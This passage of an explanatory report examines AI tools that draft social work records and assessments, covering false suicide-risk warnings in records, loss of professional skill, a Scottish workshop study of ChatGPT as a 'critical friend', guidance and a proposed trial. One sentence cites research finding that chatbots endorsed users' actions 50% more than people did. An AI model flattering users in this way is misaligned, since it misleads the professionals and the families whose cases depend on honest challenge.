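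CARE reports that the tools have in some cases put false warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. The social worker who held the conversation can catch such an error from memory, but only if they read the draft soon enough and carefully enough. A manager who wasn't there may have no reason to doubt it. If the same record is later used to answer a scoring tool's questions, the mistake will also affect the score. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute sees great promise in the tools, but *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) calls for robust regulation, testing and guidance.

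Even an accurate draft may weaken professionals' skills, because many people work out what they think by writing. A social worker who has to explain in a paragraph why a mother keeps missing appointments may notice that there are two possible reasons and that they have no evidence for either. If the software supplies a fluent paragraph, they may correct the dates and never notice the gap. Watts makes a similar argument about students in the University of Kentucky's *Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI*. A student who hands over a thinking task completes the assignment without learning what it was meant to teach, and over time builds up what Watts calls "cognitive debt".

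Writing an assessment does not guarantee that a social worker thinks carefully about the case. Most of the English assessments in the SAAF trial contained little analysis, and social workers wrote them years before tools that draft assessments arrived. For some social workers, a draft that included an alternative explanation might be an improvement.

Gillon and colleagues ran three workshops with 16 Scottish justice social workers, who work with people in the criminal justice system. In the first, the social workers assessed the risk in a fictional case using Scotland's standard tool. In the second, they tried ChatGPT on another fictional case, and in the third they discussed how it had affected their thinking. According to the report, published by Iriss, they valued ChatGPT as a "critical friend" that could challenge their assumptions. One said that people who know a case well can become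 "fixated on what you know".

However, a critical friend has to be willing to disagree, and Gillon and colleagues cite research in which chatbots endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. Participants also worried about newcomers, and one said that "a newer worker might use it as a bit more of a crutch". The study usefully records what practitioners think, but it can't show whether their assessments got better or worse, because everyone used ChatGPT second and on a different case, and there was no comparison group.

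Professional guidance mostly tells social workers to check the output. The British Association of Social Workers says in its *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025) that human oversight, critical thinking and reflection remain essential. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that social workers have the time and skill to check. In *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Stone (2025) studied practitioners who supervise social work students on placement. None of them knew of an AI policy at their workplace, and a few were trying out AI tools on their own, often covertly. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, a study of English training courses, found that educators were also worried about over-reliance and critical thinking.

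Under the EU's draft guidelines, software that summarises a conversation with someone applying for public services would not be subject to the high-risk rules if the case handler was present and able to check the summary. Case handlers may be less likely to check a summary when many others are waiting.

An agency could keep most of the time savings by letting the software transcribe the conversation while the social worker writes the analysis. If the agency also wants AI to draft an analysis, it could show the draft only after the social worker has written their own. To find out whether writing first protects skill, the agency could randomly assign some staff to write first and others to edit an AI draft, then question both groups about their cases without letting them consult the files.
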